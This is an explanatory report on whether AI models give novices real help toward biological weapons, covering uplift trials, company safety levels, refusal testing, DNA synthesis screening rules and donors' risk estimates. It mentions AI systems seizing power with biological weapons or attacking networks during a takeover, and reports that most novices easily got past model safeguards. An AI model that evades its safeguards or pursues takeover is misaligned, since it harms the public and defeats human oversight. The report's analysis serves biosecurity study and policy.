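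| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who were ready to do the laboratory work succeeded (21%). On the new count, 12 of 29 did (41%). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made mistakes before the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given these people bad advice. The 2025 models also did badly on poorly written questions, but models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

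The 41% figure is probably too high. People who chose correctly may have been more capable than the rest, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the lab work anyway. The figure also covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show how far ahead of the internet group a better model would have put them. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift, but a new trial would have to confirm that, because better advice doesn't necessarily make beginners more successful.

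### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

Novices using AI models got over three times as many answers right on a computer as novices without them, but did perhaps 1.4 times as well at a lab bench. The age of the models doesn't explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used much the same generation, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions, in precise technical language and with the relevant facts included. A beginner facing a dish of dying cells may not know which facts matter or what to ask next, and may not recognise a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used AI more didn't do better, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. The same difficulty appeared in on-screen tasks, where Zhang and colleagues' novices often scored below the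 models they were using.

One wrong answer can also make a laboratory procedure fail, whereas a test scores each answer separately. A model that scores 43.8% on virology questions does twice as well as a virologist under test conditions, but it is still wrong more often than right. For example, if an experiment depends on five pieces of advice and each has an 80% chance of being correct, all five will be right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

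Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching somebody handle cells seems to teach tacit knowledge that a written explanation doesn't. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Some of the disagreement is statistical, because the ratio between two groups' success rates depends on how hard the task is. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, so the ratio could not have reached 2 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. On very hard questions, where the internet group gets 5% right, the ratio can be much higher. The plausible ranges are also close to each other. At the low end of Zhang and colleagues' estimate, novices with AI would get about 12% right, or 2.4 times the internet group's score.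 That ratio is just inside the range Hong and colleagues give for a typical laboratory task. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from studies this different.

AI's help on written tasks may carry over better to lab work for trained people, who already have the manual skills. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for planning gene edits, which junior researchers used in successful experiments. This was a demonstration, not a controlled trial. Every controlled laboratory trial covered here tested novices, who may be the wrong people to worry about.

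### Which of the critic's points survived?

1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023. The two exercises could not show uplift, and the first controlled studies found no statistically significant uplift.

The answer to whether people can get the information elsewhere has since changed. Most of what the models know is presumably in print somewhere, but the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had the internet and hours to search, and they mostly failed to find it. Jasper Götting's early reply to the sceptics, that a synthesised answer is very different from a search, now has reasonable support for work on a computer. Amazon's result shows that the benefit doesn't always carry over to writing a whole plan.

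The second question, whether information is the obstacle, remains open. Transcripts from the Active Site trial show that many beginners failed because they had the wrong information, so information was one of the obstacles. The models of 2025 didn't remove it, since people with excellent AI models finished no more often than people without them. That result supports the critic less clearly than it first seemed to. Another laboratory trial is needed to test whether the models of 2026 remove the obstacle.

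Evaluations funded by these donors have not always produced alarming results, contrary to what critics charged. RAND received funding from Open Philanthropy and reported no significant effect. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the most rigorous trial so far, whose main finding was also null.

It is harder to dismiss the milder complaint that a small group of people, many of them paid by the same few donors, decides which abilities to test and how to explain surprising results. SecureBio staff helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' study, *ABC-Bench* and the re-analysis of the Active Site transcripts. Alex Kleinman of Active Site worked on both the laboratory trial and *ABC-Bench*. When the largest laboratory trial had a null result, SecureBio and RAND published the argument for expecting more uplift next time. Their counts come from participants' notebooks, so their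 involvement isn't a reason to disbelieve the counts, but a team with no stake in the subject should repeat the work.

### How developers classify their models

AI companies don't wait for proof from the laboratory. Most of the leading ones have set levels of biological ability that trigger extra safeguards, and they apply them when they can't rule out that a model has reached the level. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, summarise the position in 2026:

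| Company | Model | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Safeguards equivalent to its AI Safety Level 3, because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Below the next threshold, "CB-2", which concerns help for experts and novel weapons |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Below the "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, but past the alert threshold that comes before it |
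| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the critical level, with precautionary safeguards |

The companies have released newer models since then. Their levels measure somewhat different things, so a "High" from OpenAI and an alert from Google can't be used to rank the two models.

Anthropic first applied Level 3 to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues say one reason was that novices using its models did notably better on tasks about acquiring biological weapons in a series of internal trials. They also note that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants. In 2026, Anthropic reported a somewhat larger trial, with 33 PhD-level biologists, from its testing of Claude Mythos Preview. With AI, they earned 64% of the available marks for planning in a catastrophic scenario, compared with 37% with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, though graders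 judged none of the plans fully workable. This is the best available sign that experts gain from AI, but the company was testing its own product, and the trial covered only written plans.

Anthropic's stricter safeguards are consistent with the null result from Active Site. Anthropic claims only that its model could plausibly help, and Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task includes a 2.5-fold benefit. Whether a company should act on that possibility depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. Outsiders have trouble checking the judgement either way. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of companies' reports on chemical and biological testing in which no report met the reviewers' standard for what it should contain.

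Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio built a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts. A well-behaved public model should decline 398 of them and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology that an over-cautious model might refuse. The test doesn't measure uplift, but it is cheaper than testing for uplift, can be run on every new model, and gives companies a score they can act on directly. It also addresses a weakness in the models' safeguards, which about 90% of the novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study reported no difficulty getting past.

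As capable models spread, some developers have also begun comparing new models with ones already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection, in which novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. One group used Reflection's Beam and the other used Kimi K3, an existing rival model. Specialists had identified 14 things a workable plan should contain. The Beam group scored lower on these, and fewer of its members scored any points.

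Reflection wanted to know how much Beam's release would add to existing risk, so a rival model was a sensible baseline. But the comparison doesn't measure uplift over the internet. A company could pass such a test with a model that gives novices substantial help, as long as a competitor's model gives them more. Reflection's trial also involved no laboratory work, though the company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

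## What has funding for DNA synthesis screening achieved?

Donors helped pay for free screening software and for some of the people who argued that screening should be compulsory. In November 2026 the United States issued its first screening rules backed by independent testing and serious penalties. But DNA companies were checking orders years before Open Philanthropy made its first biosecurity grant, so donors can claim only part of the credit.

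### How a seller checks an order

A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it online by sending a text file of the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Screening takes place between the order and the shipment and has three parts.

- **The sequence.** Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match with something dangerous is called a "sequence of concern". Some matches are false alarms, because dangerous organisms also carry harmless genes. Guidance for sellers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains that US rules let them exempt sequences with no known link to disease or toxicity.
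- **The customer.** If the software flags an order, the seller looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A virology laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus, while the same order from someone with no laboratory would be suspicious.
- **The records.** The seller keeps a record of who ordered what, so that investigators can trace a purchase later.

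Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the problem from the viewpoint of a chief executive whose company makes synthetic DNA. A firm that skips the checks may win an order that a careful firm refused, and one careless seller can undermine the screening done by all the others.

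Most current software flags sequences that resemble known threats, and Gammack warns that this will become less reliable as AI produces designs that look less like anything in nature. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported gaps in the software in October 2025, after the companies had shipped fixes. Screening therefore needs regular updates and funding for them.

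### Why donors care about the DNA order

Screening checks a physical step, the DNA order, so it works no matter where an attacker got the knowledge. This makes it an unusually safe choice for a donor who is unsure how much AI helps attackers. The largest trial so far found that chatbots give novices little help at the laboratory bench. If that holds, screening still hinders people who never needed the help. If AI instead gives ten times as many people the knowledge they need, screening will stop about ten times as many of them.

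Sentinel Bio has made DNA orders one of its main subjects. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what the fund wants to achieve by 2030:

- more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers
- 90% of sellers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests
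- attackers should not be able to tell easily which sellers might let an order through
- legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble

The third goal matters because raising the average quality of screening does little good if the worst sellers are easy to find. Suppose that 80% of sellers screened orders and 90% of those sellers caught a dangerous one. An attacker who picked a seller at random would fail 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), which would cut successful purchases by a factor of about three and a half. But an attacker who knew which sellers did not screen could avoid screening by ordering from one of them.

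Monrad and colleagues also think that screening could be a rehearsal for controls on other biotechnology, since nobody yet knows how to design safeguards that keep out attackers without obstructing scientists. Sentinel Bio is starting a second programme on other physical steps, such as experiments that laboratories do for paying clients. But it acknowledges that technical change could make screening less robust than it had hoped, in which case it would give the work a lower priority.

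### The checks that existed before the donors

Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies took the first steps to prevent misuse. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by RAND researchers, dates the first screening software for DNA sellers to the mid-2000s. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not properly vetted the purchase. The same year, a federal advisory board recommended that the government write screening guidance, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal study.

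Sellers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its own voluntary guidance in 2010, the first from any national government. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that the consortium had a person review possible matches, whereas the federal method relied on an automatic rule. The federal method was more demanding in another respect.

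Philanthropy played a part in this early period, though the money did not come from longtermists. The Sloan Foundation paid for a 2007 study of how to govern synthetic DNA, which discussed having companies screen orders. Gerald Epstein, who later wrote the RAND history, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer now at Stanford, were co-authors.

A working system for screening DNA orders already existed when Open Philanthropy took up biosecurity in 2015, but it was voluntary, and smaller sellers had to find or pay for suitable software.

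### IBBIS and SecureDNA

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, spent several years working with scientists and companies to develop the Common Mechanism, free software for screening DNA orders. It then set up an independent nonprofit in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which took over the tool. IBBIS publishes the code so that any DNA seller can use or inspect it. The first executive director of IBBIS was Piers Millett, who had worked with Andrew Snyder-Beattie in 2017 to estimate the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens.

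SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that grew out of work by Kevin Esvelt and a group of cryptographers, offers free DNA synthesis screening. Companies worry about revealing customers' designs to an outside service, and publishing a full list of dangerous sequences would itself be a hazard. SecureDNA uses encryption to check the designs against the list without exposing either.

Although donors can easily be linked to these organisations, it is hard to tell exactly how much they spent on each screening tool. Open Philanthropy's grant to NTI covered the whole biosecurity programme, and its early grant to Esvelt's SecureBio was for research on advanced biotechnology in general.

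Sentinel Bio's connection is more direct. On 6 November 2026 it announced that Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building the Common Mechanism, had joined to run its DNA security programme. The announcement credits her with driving the tool's adoption worldwide, but doesn't give the number of companies using it. The share of companies that screen doesn't show how many use either of the free tools that donors funded, because US rules have let sellers choose commercial software or write their own.

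Free screening tools probably matter most to small DNA sellers. Large companies had screened for years with their own systems, and the fee for outside software is a bigger burden for a new firm. Free tools also make a legal mandate easier to defend, since lawmakers can require screening without forcing small companies to buy an expensive product.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, to which RAND had contributed drafts, agencies that fund life-science research would make buying screened DNA a condition of their grants. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* noted at the time that most synthetic DNA companies already screened their orders. The order would mainly give the rest a financial reason to start screening.

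The White House science office (OSTP) set out the details in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers with federal life-science funding could buy DNA, or benchtop synthesizers that make DNA in the laboratory, only from sellers and manufacturers that followed the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two planned stages. From 26 April 2025, sellers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, against lists of regulated agents. From 13 October 2026, they would check much shorter pieces and also look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a listed organism.

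Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the framework stayed in place. In April, the Johns Hopkins centre, which runs a website to help sellers and laboratories comply, was still telling companies to prepare for the first stage. On 5 May, nine days after that stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which mainly concerned risky research on pathogens. The order gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Trump wanted stronger enforcement and wider screening that would cover research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated quarter of human pathogen research in the United States.

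The 90 days ended in early August 2025 without a new framework. Officials had said the old rules would change but not how, so companies had to guess. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out on 2 October 2026 that the framework's stricter second stage was eleven days away. Sellers would have to start identifying sequences by their function, but the government still had not published the guidance it had promised on how to do that.

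### The rules of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November, 15 months late. The fullest account of it is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan, who work on biological policy there. The table compares the policy with what it replaced.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
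|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same recipients, and anyone they pass the funding to |
| Whom they may buy from | Sellers that follow the framework | Certified "Adherent Suppliers" |
| Shortest sequence that sellers check | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | Mostly the sellers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests screeners and suppliers |
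| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | Machines must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Sellers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. The policy takes effect in phases and comes fully into force in October 2027.

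The penalties are the biggest change. A university that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. University administrators will probably take the policy more seriously than the earlier guidance.

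The rules still apply only to people who take federal money. A terrorist working alone is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy affects him mainly if it leads sellers to screen everyone. Many might, since one system for all customers is simpler to run than two. But they don't have to, and a seller with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Officials are supposed to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it includes no means of enforcing that. On this point the administration fell short of what Trump had ordered in 2025. The rules affect insiders more directly, because people who work in federally funded laboratories now have to order through a verified system.

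*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, describes how three experts welcomed the policy and listed its gaps. Endy thought moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt said the rules would make misuse harder, but he thought that some key terms were vague, that determined attackers might still find ways around the checks, and that the rules would create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open. The policy also covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer trade-ins or buy back old ones, but they don't have to.

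Gronvall considered screening necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Screening's supporters can mostly accept that view, even if they disagree about how to divide the money. NTI complained that a future administration could rewrite an executive policy and that only Congress could cover everyone.

### The bill in Congress

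Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would make the Commerce Department require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, give NIST a place to test biosecurity tools, and have the government review its scattered powers over biotechnology. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the screening requirement would cover every company selling to any American customer, with audits and simulated attacks to test compliance.

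In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter. The AI companies gave up little by signing, since the duties would fall on another industry. The DNA manufacturers would have to follow the rules, so their support is better evidence that the rules are workable.

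Their support may also be self-interested, since established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps out new competitors, a form of what economists call regulatory capture. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this danger is small because the market has many competing sellers, cheap screening tools are available, and the government could adapt its standards to different kinds of business. These are reasonable points, but cheap tools will remain available only as long as somebody keeps paying to maintain the free ones. If NIST's verification tests turn out to be expensive, a small seller could also struggle to get certified even with free software.

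By November the House had its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI asked the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It wanted binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. California was also considering a screening bill. Gammack praised the state for acting but preferred a national law, because sellers would struggle with rules that differed by state.

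### Britain and the European Union

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, similar in that respect to the American guidance of 2010. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require sellers across the EU to check for dangerous sequences. The proposal is closer to the Cotton and Klobuchar bill than to Trump's policy, because it would regulate DNA sales regardless of who funds the buyer.

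American rules may affect screening abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but much less so for companies that sell only in their home market.

### What can donors take credit for?

By 2010, companies and the federal government, not AI safety donors, had settled on the basic design of screening, which checks both sequences and customers. The Sloan Foundation had funded some of the early thinking. The 2026 policy kept that design and added verification and penalties.

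Donors can more plausibly take credit for the free tools. NTI developed the Common Mechanism while Open Philanthropy was one of its funders, and the companies' consortium had not produced a free, open tool for every seller. A company or government agency might eventually have built one, but companies had little reason to give software away.

Donors' influence on the rules is harder to trace. Several people called for compulsory screening in 2023, including Mark Dybul, whose statement came from a project with no known longtermist donor, and Jonas Sandbrink, whose doctorate Open Philanthropy was funding. It is therefore hard to say whose proposal reached the drafters of Biden's order. The extension to benchtop machines matches a specific proposal more closely. NTI called for screening on these machines in a May 2023 report, and the health department's revised guidance covered them that October.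 But the department had been revising its guidance since 2020, so NTI may have strengthened an idea that officials already had.

Trump's order has an even weaker connection to the donors. The order mainly concerned laboratory research, and it came from an administration that had just revoked Biden's AI order. Sentinel Bio describes Alexanian as a key adviser to several major policy efforts on screening and thanks allies inside and outside government for the new policy, but it doesn't say which provisions she or its grantees proposed. As a funder, Sentinel Bio also has an interest in presenting a government decision as a milestone in its own programme.

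The donors' most important contribution may have been to keep specialists working on the subject while the government changed its policy. The Johns Hopkins centre explained the 2024 framework to the companies that had to follow it. When the new policy finally appeared, NTI had staff who could identify its gaps within a week and tell Congress how to fill them. But the same small group also provides much of the outside assessment of this work. Two of the three experts in the Science report, Esvelt and Gronvall, work with organisations that Open Philanthropy has funded heavily. Both criticised the policy, so the funding doesn't seem to have silenced them, but neither is a detached judge of whether screening deserves the priority it gets.

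It is too early to know how many dangerous orders the rules will stop, since they don't apply in full until October 2027. The funding could be good value even if it deserves only a small share of the credit, because Open Philanthropy's published grant to NTI was $6 million over three years, and only part of that went to screening.

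## Do donors think biological misuse is the largest AI risk?

The grantmakers whose estimates are public rank biological misuse well below AI takeover. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, posted on an effective altruism forum, Ajeya Cotra (2025) put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy alongside its biosecurity team, was trying to persuade people to leave AI work for biosecurity, even though she thought AI risk "a lot more important overall".

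She said biology wasn't her field and that she was partly deferring to others, mainly Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the head of the biosecurity team. He had given the same range in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded two months earlier, when he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival within our lifetimes at 1–3%. He thought this made him more likely to die that way than in a car accident. Both statements therefore rest mainly on his judgement.

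### What the 1–3% covers

Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, asked Cotra whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause. Cotra guessed that it included cases where people use chatbots or biological design tools to make worse pathogens and then release them, deliberately or by accident. She thought it excluded cases where AI systems use biological weapons to take over, which presumably fall under the 20–30%.

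The 1–3% also covers attacks and accidents in which AI plays no part, so the risk from AI-enabled misuse must be smaller. For human-caused biological catastrophes that kill a large fraction of humanity, Snyder-Beattie guesses that about 80% of the risk comes from terrorists and other non-state groups, 15% from state weapons programmes and 5% from well-meaning scientists, though he warns readers not to take these numbers too literally. If the same shares hold for extinction, non-state attackers account for about 1.6 percentage points of a 2% biological risk. Some of these attackers would succeed only because of AI, but he doesn't say how many.

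Snyder-Beattie's later writing makes the figure harder to interpret. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he says he now thinks that even exotic biological threats are unlikely to kill everyone directly, and that most of the existential risk is probably indirect. A pandemic might cause a collapse from which industrial civilisation never recovers, or AI systems might use biological weapons to seize power or to bargain. He therefore counts AI takeover as a source of biological risk, whereas Cotra guessed that his number left it out. If the 2% included takeover, and takeover made up half of it, misuse and accidents would account for 1%.

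### Why a smaller risk can still get the money

At the middle of each range, 25% for AI and 2% for biology, AI is 12.5 times as large a risk. But donors pay for reductions in risk, so they also need to know how much of each risk their money can remove. A programme that halved the biological risk would remove one percentage point, which is equivalent to cutting the AI risk by 4%, from 25% to 24%. A donor who thinks a programme can halve the biological risk should therefore fund it, unless the same money would cut the AI risk by more than one percentage point.

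If the programme cut the biological risk by only a tenth, it would remove 0.2 points, and a 0.8% cut in the AI risk would do as much good. The table repeats this calculation for the ends of Cotra's ranges.

| | AI 30%, biology 1% | AI 25%, biology 2% | AI 20%, biology 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk as a multiple of biological risk | 30 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| Cut in AI risk that matches halving the biological risk | 1.7% | 4% | 7.5% |
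| Cut in AI risk that matches removing a tenth of the biological risk | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Uncertainty about the size of the two risks matters about as much here as uncertainty about how well the programme works. The comparison also depends on the share of AI risk that a given sum would remove, which nobody knows. Cotra's case for biosecurity rests largely on her sense that this share is hard to increase. She described AI safety work as murky, with people often unsure whether they were helping, while biosecurity had plenty of straightforward projects that "could take a big bite out of the problem".

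Snyder-Beattie chose biosecurity for similar reasons. When he and Wiblin worked at the same institute in Oxford, almost everyone there concentrated on AI. He considers biological risk very tractable and extremely neglected, with fewer than 100 people working full-time on strategies for the worst cases. He told Wiblin that he didn't think AI risk was more than ten times as important. If AI risk is 30%, the figure he used as an example, that is true only at the top of his 1–3% range for biological risk.

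Their argument holds only if biosecurity is considerably more tractable than AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed about 5.4 times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. If a 1% increase in spending removed the same fraction of either risk, an extra dollar for AI safety would have done about 2.3 times as much good as an extra dollar for biosecurity (12.5 ÷ 5.4). Biosecurity would therefore have to be about 2.3 times as tractable to justify its share, and more than that to justify a larger one. This calculation leaves out other funders, and including them could change the answer in either direction.

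Lifland objected that comparing chances of catastrophe ignores the value of making a future with advanced AI go better, and he wasn't sure whether Cotra had counted AI-enabled coups. She agreed that people motivated by these concerns had a stronger reason to stay in AI. But most of the generalists she was addressing worked on AI takeover or more ordinary misuse, and she thought the comparison with biology was fair for them. She also thought it slightly understated the case for biology, because pandemic defences would help against an AI system that tried to start a pandemic.

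### The Four Pillars plan

The work Cotra recommended is part of the biosecurity team's Four Pillars plan, which is meant to keep people alive and essential services running until researchers find a treatment if prevention fails and an outbreak happens. Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A", and in August 2025 most of his budget went to it. Prevention includes better DNA synthesis screening, safeguards in AI models, and support for scientists who want to rule out making mirror bacteria.

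The plan starts from the problem that an attacker can choose from a vast number of possible pathogens. Snyder-Beattie estimates that vaccinating a population against one virus can cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making the virus, and the vaccine may do nothing against the next one. But any pathogen that infects people has to physically enter their bodies. He thinks most of the danger comes through the lungs, because people can more easily clean or cover other routes, such as food, water and skin. A good air filter should work even against an unknown pathogen.

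The four pillars are:

- Personal protective equipment, mainly reusable rubber-like masks called elastomeric respirators. The model he showed Wiblin filters out about 99% of particles, runs for six months on one set of filters and lasts 20 years in storage. If two people both wear one, each breathes in about a ten-thousandth of what the other gives off. Wiblin had paid about $50 for his, and Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that the price can fall to $10.
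- Buildings where people can safely take the masks off. The options include filtered air blown in by fans, disinfectant vapours like those in theatre fog machines, and eventually ultraviolet lamps. He thinks that households might be able to improvise some of this from things they already own.
- Detection that doesn't depend on knowing what to look for. SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, for example, monitors wastewater from more than 20 sites. This matters most for an infection that spreads widely before anyone falls ill.
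- Medical countermeasures designed once the pathogen is known. Snyder-Beattie thinks that every organism that copies itself must have some working part that a drug could jam, but he doesn't expect the technology to find such drugs quickly within the plan's two-and-a-half-year schedule.

At $10 each, 30 million respirators for essential workers would cost $300 million. He has suggested that philanthropists could buy them if governments won't, and has estimated that the first three pillars could be largely in place by the end of 2027 for under $1 billion. If that money halved a 2% risk, it would remove one percentage point for about $1 billion. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than that to AI safety this year, and would have to cut the AI risk by over 4% to get more risk reduction per dollar.

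### Could the plan halve the risk?

The figure of one half comes from Wiblin, who said in his introduction that the team thought the plan could reduce the worst biological risks "by at least half, possibly a whole bunch more". Snyder-Beattie goes further in his post, claiming that simple, cheap countermeasures could deal with the vast majority of existential biological risk.

The plan addresses most of the risk as he describes it. He attributes over 95% of it to attacks on the human body, less than 5% to attacks on agriculture and less than 1% to attacks on the habitability of the planet. He calculated that even if all photosynthesis stopped, the atmosphere would hold more than 1,000 years' worth of oxygen. A report by his colleague Adin Richards on surviving the loss of crops found that existing factories could use natural gas to make enough food for hundreds of millions of people.

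Whether the plan would work is harder to judge, because fairly modest changes in confidence about each part change the result a lot. Suppose the plan needs four things to go right in a worst-case outbreak: respirators reach essential workers in time, people use them properly, they have clean places to eat and sleep, and researchers find a treatment before supplies run out. If each has an 85% chance, all four happen about 52% of the time, and the plan removes about half of the total risk (0.95 × 0.52). If each has a 60% chance, all four happen 13% of the time, and the plan removes only about an eighth of the total risk.

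Snyder-Beattie would probably say that this calculation is too strict, because many threats don't need every pillar. Respirators alone might hold off a virus that spreads only between people, at least for a while. But he also says such a virus is less likely to cause extinction, since people could survive by staying apart. The worst cases involve something like mirror bacteria that persist in soil and dust. Protecting people from those would take clean buildings as well as masks, and perhaps better masks than the ones he wants to buy.

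Most of the plan was untested when he described it:

- He had never worn the respirator for a full working week, though his team planned to try.
- In a sealed space, the disinfectant vapour can reduce airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. In a real building, where air moves in and out, he expected a factor of about 30.
- He expected the wastewater system to be able to spot an outbreak by the end of 2025 only once about 1% of a population had been infected, which he called "not very good".
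- He knew of nobody working full-time on how households could protect their homes.
- He knew of no large government order for the respirators apart from one by the US Defense Department.

He also named situations the plan doesn't cover well. A state might use biological weapons after a nuclear attack had destroyed the infrastructure needed to respond. An AI system trying to take over might attack computer networks at the same time, or use drones to kill people. The second possibility matters a great deal if much of the remaining existential risk comes from indirect routes such as AI takeover, as he now thinks.

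It is reasonable to hope that a finished system that has been through realistic trials would halve the risk. For the plan as it stood in 2025, a reduction of a tenth is easier to defend, though the money Coefficient Giving has committed since then may have improved the plan's chances. Even a reduction of a tenth could be worth paying for. The respirators and detection would also help in an ordinary pandemic, and Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that there is about an even chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years.

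### What outside forecasters think

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and 80 were experts, including 14 on biological risk. Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biological risk expert put the chance of an engineered pathogen causing human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. Their estimates were much closer for a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, at 3% and 0.8%.

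Both groups of outside forecasters ranked biology below AI and nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe and of extinction. Open Philanthropy's staff also put biology below AI. The experts' 1% matches the bottom of Snyder-Beattie's range. However, only seven biological risk experts answered the final survey, and the institute had recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk.

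The median expert expected no bioweapon attack to kill more than 100,000 people before 2050, yet gave a 1% chance of extinction by the end of the century. Williams suggests the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to specific causes, or may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen. The superforecasters have a better record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

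A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered smaller disasters and asked directly about AI. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

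The 1.5% figure rests on the experts' guesses about how useful an AI with such a score would be to an attacker, so it shouldn't be read as the current annual risk. The largest laboratory trial since then found that models of that generation didn't make novices significantly more likely to succeed. The survey also gives some support to donors who put prevention first. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required DNA sellers to screen orders and customers.

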